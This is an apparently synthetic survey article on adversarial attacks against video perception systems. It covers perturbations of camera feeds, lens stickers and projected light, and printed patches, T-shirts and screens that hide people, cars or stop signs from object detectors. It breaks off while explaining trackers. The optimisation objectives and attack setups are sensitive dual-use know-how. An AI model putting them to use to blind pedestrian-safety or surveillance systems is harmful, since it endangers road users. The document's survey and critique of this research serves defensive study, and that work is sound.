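# Adversarial attacks on video streams: altered objects and constant perturbations of the camera feed

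## How a video stream becomes a decision, and where it can be altered

An adversarial attack on a video stream deliberately changes the filmed scene, the light entering the camera or the frames leaving it so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Such models detect pedestrians for cars and roadside warning systems, track people through surveillance footage and recognise events such as a fall in a care home. A person watching the altered video may notice nothing unusual. Research began with still images. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to compute such changes by gradient optimisation. Work on video followed about five years later and raised new difficulties, because a live stream keeps moving during the attack.

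### From scene to decision

A camera on a pole above a road junction might film a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) uses footage from such a camera in South Carolina.

Light from the pedestrian first passes through the lens. In any real lens, a small share of the light bounces between the glass elements and lands on the sensor as polygons, or "ghosts", which become visible when a strong lamp is near (Man, Li and Gerdes, *GhostImage*, 2020). The camera also adjusts its aperture or exposure time to the brightness of the scene, so a bright light can darken everything else in the picture.

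The sensor turns this light into numbers, with each cell of a typical sensor measuring only one colour. The image signal processor then converts these numbers into a colour picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the usual order of steps: subtract the sensor's bias, fill in the missing colours at every pixel (demosaicing), scale the colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral (white balance), correct the remaining colour errors, and compress the range of brightness. Models typically work on the processed picture, according to *SoK* (2024), a security review of camera pipelines in autonomous vehicles. An attacker who prints a pattern or shines a light therefore has to predict how all these steps will change it, unlike one who edits the finished frame.

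A finished frame is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values that are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) represent a video as an array of size N × H × W × C, where N is the number of frames, H the height, W the width and C the number of colour channels. C3D, a common target in this literature, is a model that names the activity in a short video. Its input is 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 602,112 numbers, and an attacker who can reach the data could change any of them.

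The frames then travel to the computer that runs the model. In Hasan and colleagues' scenario, a small roadside computer runs an object detector and passes the result to a radio unit, which warns approaching vehicles about the pedestrian. If the detector outputs nothing, the unit signals that the intersection is clear. The harm an error causes depends on this last stage, the logic that acts on the output. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes how a misclassified object can lead to a flawed plan and then to a dangerous action. The logic can also limit the effect of errors, since a system that averages its outputs over a second may be unaffected by a single bad frame.

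### Detectors, trackers and action recognisers

An object detector handles one frame at a time. It outputs boxes, each with a label such as "person" and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Mask R-CNN, which Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) attacked in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, also outlines each object pixel by pixel. Systems generally discard boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so an attacker can make a pedestrian vanish without producing a convincing alternative label. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.4 is enough. Other attacks produce boxes where there is nothing, or put the wrong label on a real object.

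A multi-object tracker links detections across frames so that each object keeps one identity. The dominant design is tracking by detection, and *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) reviews its components. In every new frame, the detector supplies boxes, and the tracker predicts where the box for each object it already follows should be. It commonly does this with a Kalman filter, which combines a predicted position with a measured one. *FusionSORT* (2025) describes constant velocity as the usual motion model. The tracker then matches predictions to boxes, so pedestrian 12 keeps that identity if a new box lies close to the predicted position. The tracker can use a prediction to keep following an object that the detector misses, but if it matches a false box to an object, that box affects the next prediction.

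An action recogniser names the activity shown in a clip, a short run of consecutive frames, often 16 to 64. It needs several frames because a single picture of a raised hand does not show which way the hand is moving. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Shasha Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a model is applied to a continuous stream. A window slides along the video and advances by a fixed number of frames, called the stride. With a window of 16 and a stride of 8, the first clip covers frames 1 to 16 and the second covers frames 9 to 24. The model scores every possible action in each window, and the system smooths the scores into curves over time and uses them to identify the current action. To hide an action, an attacker has to keep its score low across successive windows.

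C3D applies filters that span both space and time. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) attacked another design, in which one network processes each frame and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, combines the results. The models have since changed a good deal, but those attacked in *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still take clips as input. They included V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and InternVideo2, general-purpose video models that users adapt to particular tasks. One of the tasks in the paper was to anticipate the next action.

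### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, chosen by optimisation, that makes a model give a wrong output. Here x is the clean input, f(x) is the model's output, which is assumed to be correct, and δ is the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer t, chosen in advance, so that f(x + δ) = t. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a targeted attack makes a model label a clip of bowling as writing on a board. Targeted attacks are generally harder because only one wrong answer counts as success.

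The attacker searches for δ with the same kind of calculation used to train the model. In training, a program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixel values instead, and changes the pixels to increase the error, usually in many small steps.

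With no limit on δ, an attacker could trivially succeed by swapping in a different video. Digital attacks are therefore limited in size, most often by a cap on the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm). *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets the cap at 10, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere between 110 and 130, a shift of up to about 4 percent of the full scale. Two other measures, defined in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), are L0, the number of pixels that differ between the original and altered pictures, and L2, the Euclidean distance between them.

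Tiny changes to pixels can alter a model's output partly because their effects add up, an argument that Guesmi and colleagues take from earlier work on linear models. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Over 602,112 inputs, that rise can be large even though no single pixel has changed visibly. Real networks are not linear, however, and researchers have not agreed on a full explanation.

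What counts as a small perturbation depends on the type of attack. A limit on how much each pixel can change suits digital attacks but few others. A pattern on an object has to survive printing and filming, so it is usually strong and takes the form of a patch, a visible design confined to one region and measured by its area. Dots on a camera lens appear in the video as translucent blurs.

Early attacks computed a new perturbation for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that one universal perturbation, computed in advance, can work on many new inputs. By their definition, the perturbation v must stay within the size bound, and for a picture x drawn at random, the probability that f(x + v) differs from f(x) must reach a level that the attacker chooses. The share of pictures on which this happens is the fooling rate. With the cap of 10, they reached fooling rates between 77.8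 and 93.7 percent against six image classifiers, on pictures they had not used in the computation. For one classifier, 500 pictures were enough to compute a perturbation that fooled it on more than 30 percent of new pictures. A universal perturbation that is the same in every frame of a stream is a constant perturbation.

Fooling rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted every label that changed, whereas Xia and colleagues counted only predictions that were correct before the attack. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, so a 50 percent fooling rate is a stronger result for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one.

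### What the attacker knows of the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. Few outsiders know this much about a commercial system. The main reason to study the case anyway, according to NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

Black-box attacks cover several cases in which the attacker has less access to the model. An attacker with score queries can submit inputs and read the model's confidence, which is enough to estimate a gradient. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to one copy of the video, subtracts it from another, and compares the two scores. The difference gives the slope in one direction, and many random patterns together give an approximate gradient. Jiang and colleagues allow their attacker only the top label and its probability. The drawback of estimating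 a gradient this way is the number of queries it needs. NIST puts recent black-box techniques at typically under 1,000, but a video often has a hundred times as many input values as a still image, so the estimate takes more queries.

With label queries, the attacker sees only the model's final answer, without a score. The attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still wrong.

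An attacker without any access to the target model computes a perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and relies on it to fool the target too. This is called transfer, and its success rate varies. A universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on the classifier VGG-19 fooled each of five other classifiers on more than 53 percent of pictures, while one computed on GoogLeNet fooled other classifiers on 39 to 46 percent. Publicly available models may have made surrogates easier to find. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes attacks on specialised video systems that start from the open foundation models those systems are built on and require no knowledge of the finished system's task.

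The term "gray-box attack" is also common in the literature, but it is of limited use because its definition varies. NIST uses it for everything between full and minimal attacker knowledge, while Guesmi and colleagues apply it to transfer. It is safer to specify exactly what the attacker can see.

How much an attacker knows about the model is also separate from which parts of the system they can access. In the study by Man and colleagues, the stronger of the two attackers knows every weight of the classifier but cannot touch the camera or see its images.

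### Three places to make the change

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), sorts physical attacks by whether they modify the object, the camera or the space between them. The Camera's optics and the space in front of them can count as one place, because a sticker on the lens and a beam from a projector both alter the light before it becomes data. The third place, after the object and the light, is the digital data.

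To alter an object, the attacker needs access to the scene but not to the camera. They might wear a printed shirt or spend a few minutes alone with a road sign. But they lose control once the pattern is in place. Xia and colleagues build their whole method around this difficulty, since the angle and distance change as the object and camera move, and a hand may cover part of the print.

To alter the light, an attacker needs physical access to the camera or at least a line of sight to it. Juncheng Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly translucent sticker on the lens, which takes a moment of physical access and then affects every picture. Man and colleagues worked from a distance, using a projector and an $80 zoom lens to steer a pattern into the lens ghosts. The number of pattern pixels they could deliver falls with the square of the distance, so a 32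 by 32 grid at one metre shrinks to 16 by 16 at two. Such attacks have one advantage over network intrusion, because encryption and authentication protect the data that leave the camera, and by then the picture is already false.

To alter the digital data, an attacker needs access to the network or the software. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019) describes how an intruder on a local network can reroute a camera's traffic and then freeze the picture or inject material into a live feed, since surveillance systems may leave their streaming protocols unencrypted. For cars, *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) presents a tool that sits between the camera and the driver-assistance logic. It can insert a whole frame, a horizontal stripe or only a traffic sign, but the attacker has to intercept the link at least once for each new stream. Malicious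 software on the receiving computer could also alter the video.

An attacker with that much access can use cruder methods than a faint perturbation. Hasan and colleagues erased road users by pasting in background from earlier frames of the same fixed camera, which cut detections by up to 97.59 percent and required no knowledge of the detector's weights. A perturbation has two advantages over this method. The person stays on the screen, so a guard who compares the monitor with the street finds nothing missing. And applying a precomputed perturbation takes one addition per pixel value, whether or not the camera moves.

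### Live feeds and recordings

An attacker who has a finished recording can inspect the whole video before altering it, run an optimiser for hours and, with query access, test successive versions on the model, none of which is possible with a live feed.

An attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to each frame in advance, because future frames are unknown. At 30 frames a second, the attacker has only 33 milliseconds per frame, and an optimiser that needs dozens of passes through a large model will rarely finish in that time. Even the pasting method of Hasan and colleagues, which does not optimise the picture against the target model, took 74 to 172 milliseconds per frame on graphics processors, or roughly 6 to 14 frames a second. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because it is computed before the stream begins.

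Attackers of action recognisers face a further obstacle because the clip boundaries are hidden. Shasha Li and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker may know the window length and the stride but cannot know at which frame the first window opened. A window of 16 frames has 16 possible alignments, and the right change to a frame depends on its position in the clip. When the researchers computed perturbations for the same frame as the fifth of one clip and the ninth of another, the two had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical. Overlapping windows add to the difficulty, since one frame then belongs to several clips at different positions and the attacker can send only one version of it. A constant perturbation avoids the problem because it is the same on every frame, so alignment doesn't matter, but it cannot use patterns that vary over time. Object detectors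 have no clip boundaries, so their attackers face only the other two obstacles, the unknown frames and the short time.

A shoplifter cannot specify in advance which frames will show the theft, so the attacking software has to perturb the video all day. If this also disrupts the recognition of ordinary customers, somebody may investigate.

Physical patterns count as live attacks because they are printed before filming. But researchers commonly divide video attacks by how many frames they perturb. NIST, for example, separates sparse attacks, which perturb a few frames, from dense attacks, which perturb all of them. This division does not specify whether the attacker had to see the frames first.

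### The papers of 2019

Much of the later work on video builds on four papers that authors usually cite as 2019, although two of them circulated in 2018. Readers often confuse the two cited as "Li et al. 2019". In one, Juncheng Li and co-authors made the lens stickers, and in the other, Shasha Li and co-authors attacked live video classifiers.

| Paper | System attacked | Where the change enters | Fixed or new each time | Access to the model |
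|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juncheng Li and colleagues | Image classifier, one picture at a time | Sticker on the lens | Fixed | White-box |
| Shasha Li and colleagues | Action recogniser on a live stream | Digital frames | Fixed: a repeating 16-frame sequence, or one pattern for all frames | White-box |
| Jiang and colleagues | Action recognisers on recorded clips | Digital frames | New for each video | Score queries |
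| Wei and colleagues | Recurrent action recogniser on recorded clips | Digital frames, often only a few | Mainly new for each video, with a universal variant | White-box |

The sticker paper differs from the others because its target model classifies each picture separately, without using timing, and the video only supplies pictures from changing viewpoints. Both papers by someone named Li use perturbations prepared before the camera starts. The method of Jiang and colleagues needs the finished clip and thousands of model outputs for it, so it could not run on a live feed. The same is true of most of Wei and colleagues' work, though their universal variant searches for one perturbation that works on many videos.

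None of the four targets a detector or a tracker, and none alters an object in the scene. NIST traces the separate history of altered objects back to printed spectacle frames that defeated face recognition and to black and white stickers on road signs.

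## Altering objects that the camera sees

The printed spectacles and the stickers on road signs fooled models that label one picture at a time. A pattern meant for video has to work across many frames as the camera approaches, the light changes and the object turns. The attacker has to predict these views, and in 2017 researchers disagreed about whether attackers could do this well enough.

### The objection from moving cameras

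Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's own movement would make adversarial patterns nearly harmless. They attacked YOLO, a detector that finds all the objects in a frame in a single pass and is fast enough for video. They computed perturbations for 100 photographs of stop signs, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. With the strongest of their three methods, YOLO found 29 percent of the altered signs from half a metre, against 65 percent of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones. At that distance, the fine detail of the perturbation no longer reached the detector.

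They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames and got the rest right. They argued that a car could cope with errors like these by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The experiment left little room for an attack to show an effect at 1.5 metres, where the detector missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs too. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their method needlessly optimised for changes in box coordinates and other outputs that had little to do with whether YOLO found the sign. The main weakness was that they had computed each perturbation for one fixed view. A different pattern might survive distance better, since a coarser perturbation, which they had computed on a traffic-sign classifier,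 cut YOLO's detections at 1.5 metres from 30 percent to 7 percent.

### Optimising over many views

A remedy appeared the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view inside the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation. Against a detector it works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a pattern of random colours.
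2. A program takes a photograph of the target object and pastes the pattern onto it as a camera might see it, at a random size, angle and brightness, with some noise or blur.
3. The detector processes the picture, and the program records its confidence that the object is there.
4. The program computes the gradient of that confidence for every pixel of the pattern, working backwards through the detector and the simulated view, and changes the pattern slightly to lower the confidence.
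5. It repeats this thousands of times with new photographs and new random views.

The resulting pattern keeps the detector's average confidence low across all the simulated views. Suppose one pattern lowers the confidence to 0.1 at two metres but leaves it at 0.9 at four other distances, while another lowers it to 0.4 at all five. The averages are 0.74 and 0.4, so the optimiser selects the second pattern. With a detection threshold of 0.5, that pattern hides the object at every distance, while the first hides it only at two metres.

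Step 4 works only if the simulation has a gradient, which is easy to arrange for flat prints. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used the fact that, in a simple rendering from a fixed viewpoint, each screen pixel is a weighted sum of the object's texture pixels, plus a constant. They computed the weights with the renderer for each new pose and took the gradient through that sum.

One test of the method used a 3D-printed turtle whose texture had been optimised so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from different positions around the turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball optimised to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier had labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time.

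This was strong evidence about changes in viewing angle but much weaker evidence about changes in distance. The simulation allowed any rotation, but it varied the camera distance only between 2.5 and 3 units. The method gives no guarantee outside the range of views the attacker simulates, and widening that range generally requires a stronger, more visible perturbation. Also, Lu and colleagues had made their claim about detectors, whereas the turtle fooled a classifier.

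### Printable colours and smooth patterns

A simulated view still leaves out part of the physical process. Printers cannot produce every colour a screen can, and cameras blur fine detail. Attackers usually add a term to the objective for each problem. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used both in a patch that hides people. With the random views written out, their objective is:

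minimise over p:  E[C(x, p, t)] + α · N(p) + β · V(p)

Here p is the pattern, x is a photograph and t is a random view. C is the detector's highest confidence that any box in the resulting picture contains an object, and E is the average over photographs and views. The attacker sets the weights α and β by trial to control how much the other two terms matter.

N(p) is the non-printability score. For each pixel, the program finds the closest colour in a list of colours the printer can make, and it adds up the distances:

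N(p) = Σ over pixels of min over printable colours c of |pixel − c|

The printability term is zero for a pattern made only of printable colours. Without this term, the optimised pattern might rely on a vivid green that prints as a dull one.

V(p) is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

V(p) = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

A checkerboard of single pixels scores high, while two large blocks of colour add to the score only along their shared border. The term favours large blocks because a camera can still record them from a distance. When a camera cannot separate neighbouring black and white dots, it records grey instead, which removes the perturbation.

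Researchers have handled printers' colour errors in other ways. Athalye and colleagues added random colour errors to the simulated views so that the pattern would still work when printed inaccurately. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed 960 colour cells on cloth, photographed them and fitted a function that predicts how each digital colour will look. They found this easier to optimise than a penalty whose weight they would have had to tune.

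### Stop signs that a detector misses

In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, the first detailed response to Lu and colleagues that also used stop signs and YOLO. Eykholt's group had already fooled classifiers with stickers on signs, but when they tried the same approach on YOLOv2, the perturbation failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture. They attributed this to the detector's use of context from the whole scene. YOLOv2 also divides the frame into 361 cells and makes separate predictions for each, so a sign that moves across the frame affects different predictions. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the optimisation. They minimised the highest stop-sign probability across all boxes and cells, aiming to push it below YOLOv2's default threshold of 25 percent.

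The researchers made two versions of the pattern, a full-size poster that covers the sign and a pair of rectangular stickers for its top and bottom. Each video began 30 feet (about nine metres) from the sign and ended when the sign left the frame. They computed both patterns using full access to the YOLOv2 model. To measure how well the patterns transferred to another model, they then ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then labels them.

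| Detector | Alteration | Frames missed indoors | Frames missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLOv2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Against YOLOv2, a majority vote over these frames would tend to confirm the error. The stickers worked least well when part of the sign was out of the frame, because one of the two rectangles could then be missing, whereas some of the poster was always visible. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, an early summary of the work by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), reported that the detectors did not detect the sign until it was about three to four feet away, too late for a car to react.

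Eykholt and colleagues also tried the reverse, a sticker that makes YOLOv2 detect a stop sign where none exists. When they put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 detected a stop sign in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. They had simulated fewer views for this sticker, which may explain why the rate varied so much.

By December 2017, three of the four researchers behind the original objection had changed their position. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN and carried over to physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large.

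### Patches and shirts that hide people

People differ in size, clothing and posture, whereas stop signs all look alike and the attacker knows where on them the pattern will go. To handle this variation, Thys and colleagues trained their patch on many photographs of pedestrians. They ran YOLOv2 on each photograph and pasted the patch at a fixed place within every box the detector drew around a person. They also varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast, and rotated it by up to 20 degrees.

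YOLOv2 gives each box two kinds of score, one for whether it contains any object and one for which class the object belongs to. The researchers tested patches that lowered either score or the product of the two. They measured recall, the share of people the detector still found, counting its detections on the unaltered photographs as 100 percent. Recall was 87 percent with a patch of random noise, 78 percent with the patch that lowered the class score, 39 percent with the patch that lowered the product, and 26 percent with the patch that lowered the object score. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector assign the person to a different class. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

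All these figures come from digital tests. Thys and colleagues also tested the patch physically by filming people holding a printed copy about 40 centimetres square. They reported that it seemed to work quite well but gave no count of frames. The holder had to keep it in the right position, and the patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Cloth made the problem harder, because a shirt wrinkles differently at every step. Xu and colleagues measured the wrinkles before designing the print. They filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, located its corners, up to 128 of them, in each frame, and matched the corners between frames. From the matches they fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth function that moves every point of the print as the cloth moved. For a point at position (φ, ψ), the displacement in one direction is:

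Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole print. The sum bends it, where rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The program calculates the coefficients that move each corner to its position in the camera image. The optimiser then used these recorded deformations as another kind of random view. The training data consisted of 40 short videos with 2,003 frames.

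In digital tests, the resulting print fooled YOLOv2 in 74 percent of frames, compared with 48 percent for a print designed without the fold model. For the physical test, the researchers had the shirts made and filmed 24 new videos of people walking, with one person in each video wearing the adversarial shirt.

| Print on the shirt | YOLOv2, physical fooling rate | Faster R-CNN, physical fooling rate |
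|---|---|---|
| Patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues | 18% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without the fold model | 37% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with the fold model | 57% | 47% |

The fold model also raised the fooling rate by about 20 percentage points in physical tests. Against YOLOv2, the shirt's fooling rate was 64 percent indoors and 47 percent outdoors. The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from the front and four metres from the camera. At 30 degrees the rate dropped sharply because part of the print was out of view, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Sitting down cut the rate to 32 percent because the pose hid much of the shirt. A busy crossroad had less effect, with a rate of 54 percent.

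The print also worked poorly on detectors it wasn't designed for. In digital tests, a pattern designed for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other in only 10 to 13 percent of frames. Xu and colleagues tried designing one print for both by minimising the average of the two detectors' scores. The fooling rates were 60 percent on YOLOv2 and 32 percent on Faster R-CNN, because fooling YOLOv2, the easier target, lowered the average more. When they instead gave more weight to whichever detector was harder to fool at each stage of the optimisation, the rates became 53 and 47 percent.

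### Screens that switch patterns

A single static pattern on a large solid object such as a car goes out of view as the camera moves round the object. A pattern optimised over a very wide range of angles also has to compromise between them, so it may work less well at each angle than one designed for that angle alone.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to a parked car and changed the displayed pattern as the camera moved. They divided the camera's views into ranges and optimised a separate pattern for each, with full access to the YOLOv2 detector. They kept dividing the ranges as long as this raised the fooling rate on test pictures. The objective included a smoothness term but omitted the printability term, because the patterns were not printed.

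A car fitted with screens was filmed in an underground car park from four metres away. With one static pattern on a screen at the back, YOLOv2 failed to detect the car in 43 percent of frames. Adding a second static pattern on a side screen raised this to 74 percent. The final arrangement reached 80 percent over a quarter circle around the car.

Switching patterns has a less clear benefit than adding the second screen. Over the 45-degree range behind the car, the best result was 74 percent with one set of patterns and 81 percent with two, but the two results came from different versions of the objective. Under the version that gave 74 percent, switching lowered the rate to 68 percent. From the side, one unchanging pattern reached 90 percent, while switching between two reached no more than 12 percent. Much of the quarter-circle result therefore comes from having a screen on each visible side.

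A real attacker would face further obstacles. Hoory and colleagues switched the patterns by hand, but a car on the road would need a sensor to locate the camera. At noon on a sunny day, glare cut the best fooling rate to 23 percent. The patterns worked on two other car models in 71 and 51 percent of frames, but they fooled YOLOv3 in at most 14 percent and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. A frame also counted as a success if the detector labeled the car a truck, which might make no difference to a vehicle behind the car. Patterns designed to avoid all vehicle labels had a fooling rate of 72 percent.

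### Pedestrian detectors in 2026

Most of this work assumed a camera at about eye level. Surveillance cameras point down from poles, which foreshortens a person's chest and hides part of it behind the head. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing for that view. They wrapped the pattern around a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, animated the model and rendered it from many camera positions. The objective combined these renderings with ordinary pasted patches and runs of eight consecutive frames.

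AdvSerial mainly extends expectation over transformation by rewarding consecutive missed frames. An average over separate views treats ten missed frames in a row the same as ten scattered among detections. The AdvSerial objective scores each frame near 1 if the detector's confidence is below the threshold and near 0 otherwise, then averages the scores, giving a frame more weight the more successes come just before it. A detection that interrupts a long run of misses therefore lowers the average more than other detections do. In simulation, this objective alone raised the fooling rate on YOLOv5n, a small model in the YOLO series, from 82.8 to 85.4 percent, and the full method reached 89.9 percent. The gain per frame is modest, but longer gaps in detection matter more to a system that tracks people from frame to frame.

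Huang and colleagues also matched the seams between repeated tiles of the pattern and placed them where the detector was least sensitive, partly to evade software that looks for patches by their edges.

The study's most prominent result, a fooling rate of 89.7 percent on YOLOv2, was measured on rendered images. On the same images, the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues reached 50 percent and a plain white patch reached 17 percent. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers used the older patterns as published, without adapting them to a high camera position.

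For the physical test, researchers made garments and filmed the wearers with a Hikvision surveillance camera mounted three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors. The pattern optimised for YOLOv5n pushed the detector's confidence below 0.5 in 392 of 525 images, or about 75 percent. It was less effective when the wearer moved. The detector found a person standing still in 9 percent of frames, one running in 16 percent and one walking in 36 percent, and most people filmed by street cameras are walking. For the patterns made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the physical fooling rate also fell close to zero at some angles from behind.

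The patterns transferred unevenly to newer models. In simulation, a pattern made on YOLOv2 reduced recall to 64 percent on YOLOv8n and 67 percent on YOLOv10n, but YOLOv12n still found 92 percent of people. The paper's results for Faster R-CNN conflict. One comparison gives a fooling rate of 79 percent for a pattern made on YOLOv2, while another gives 4 to 30 percent for patterns made on YOLO models.

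*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about transfer. It presents TriPatch, a method for black-box attacks that use a surrogate model. Yan, Hu and colleagues reasoned that a detector can compensate for an attack that disturbs only one of its stages, so they combined three losses. The first lowers the confidence of boxes labelled as people. The second reduces the overlap between those boxes and the person's true position. The third targets non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one. It penalises pairs of confident boxes that overlap, so the optimiser can reduce it by moving them apart or lowering their scores. Boxes that move apart are more likely to survive the deletion step, so this loss probably helps the attack mainly by lowering scores. A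 further term keeps the patch's colours moderate and its surface smooth.

The researchers report average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, and set the score for unaltered pictures at 100. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, with each patch computed on the detector it attacked, TriPatch lowered the score to 0.9 on YOLOv2, 7.0 on YOLOv9 and 28.4 on Faster R-CNN. The method of Thys and colleagues lowered it to 5.7, 15.8 and 39.4 in the same test.

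Every combination of surrogate and target also ended below 45, which suggests much better transfer than Xu and colleagues had found. However, it is unclear which detector was the surrogate and which the target, because the paper's text contradicts the labels in its results table. A patch made on YOLOv2 reduces Faster R-CNN to 1.2 according to the labels, but only to 44.3 according to the text. The higher figure fits better with the other studies, in which patterns made on YOLO models usually had much less effect on Faster R-CNN.

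All of these scores come from digital tests. In the physical tests, volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues found the patch more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. A camera on a pole is several times farther away than the 1.5 metres they describe as far range for surveillance.

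### What remains of the objection at long range

Printed patterns optimised over many views have stopped detectors from finding signs and people in most frames, over a range of several metres and tens of degrees. Lu and colleagues were therefore wrong that a change of viewpoint is enough to make a printed pattern harmless, though their argument about distance has held up better.

A pattern on an object loses detail with distance because the object covers fewer pixels. The camera in the AdvSerial tests spreads 1,920 pixels over a field of view of 87.6 degrees. At 30 metres, this gives roughly 33 pixels per metre, so a torso half a metre wide covers about 17. If the software then shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across, the size Huang and colleagues used in training, the torso covers fewer than four. No detailed pattern survives at that size, although large areas of colour might.

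Huang and colleagues found an effect at long range. They filmed a person walking between 5 and 30 metres from the camera, and the detectors' confidence fell further as the distance grew. In their discussion they extend the claim to 40 metres, a distance they did not test physically. Distant objects are also hard to detect without any attack, as the unaltered stop signs had shown in 2017, so a miss at 30 metres shows that the attack worked only if the same camera detects the person in ordinary clothes. The researchers filmed that comparison too, and in poor light the detectors lost two to five metres of reliable range even without the pattern.

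The gap in the evidence is larger for road signs. Eykholt and colleagues started their videos nine metres from the sign, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in about two thirds of a second. The driver or the software has to decide to brake well before that. Lu and colleagues had argued that an approaching car would first detect the sign correctly many times from too far away for the pattern to work, and the videos did not test this. If they are right, the outcome depends on whether the car's software keeps a sign in memory after the detector stops detecting it.

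## Making an error last from frame to frame

In driving and surveillance software, a tracker usually keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector stops finding it, so a few missed detections may not matter. To do harm, an attacker has to make the error outlast the tracker's memory or corrupt that memory.

### How a tracker bridges a gap

Tracking by detection repeats the same cycle in every frame:

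1. The detector outputs its boxes for the new frame.
2. A Kalman filter predicts where each known object should now be. For each object, it stores the position, size and shape of the box and how fast the position and size are changing. A box centred at pixel 100 and moving 4 pixels per frame should be at 104.
3. The tracker compares every predicted box with every detected one, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total mismatch. Some trackers also compare the objects' appearance.
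4. The filter corrects its estimate. If the matching box is at 108 and the filter trusts prediction and detection equally, the new position is 106. The filter also raises its estimate of the speed.
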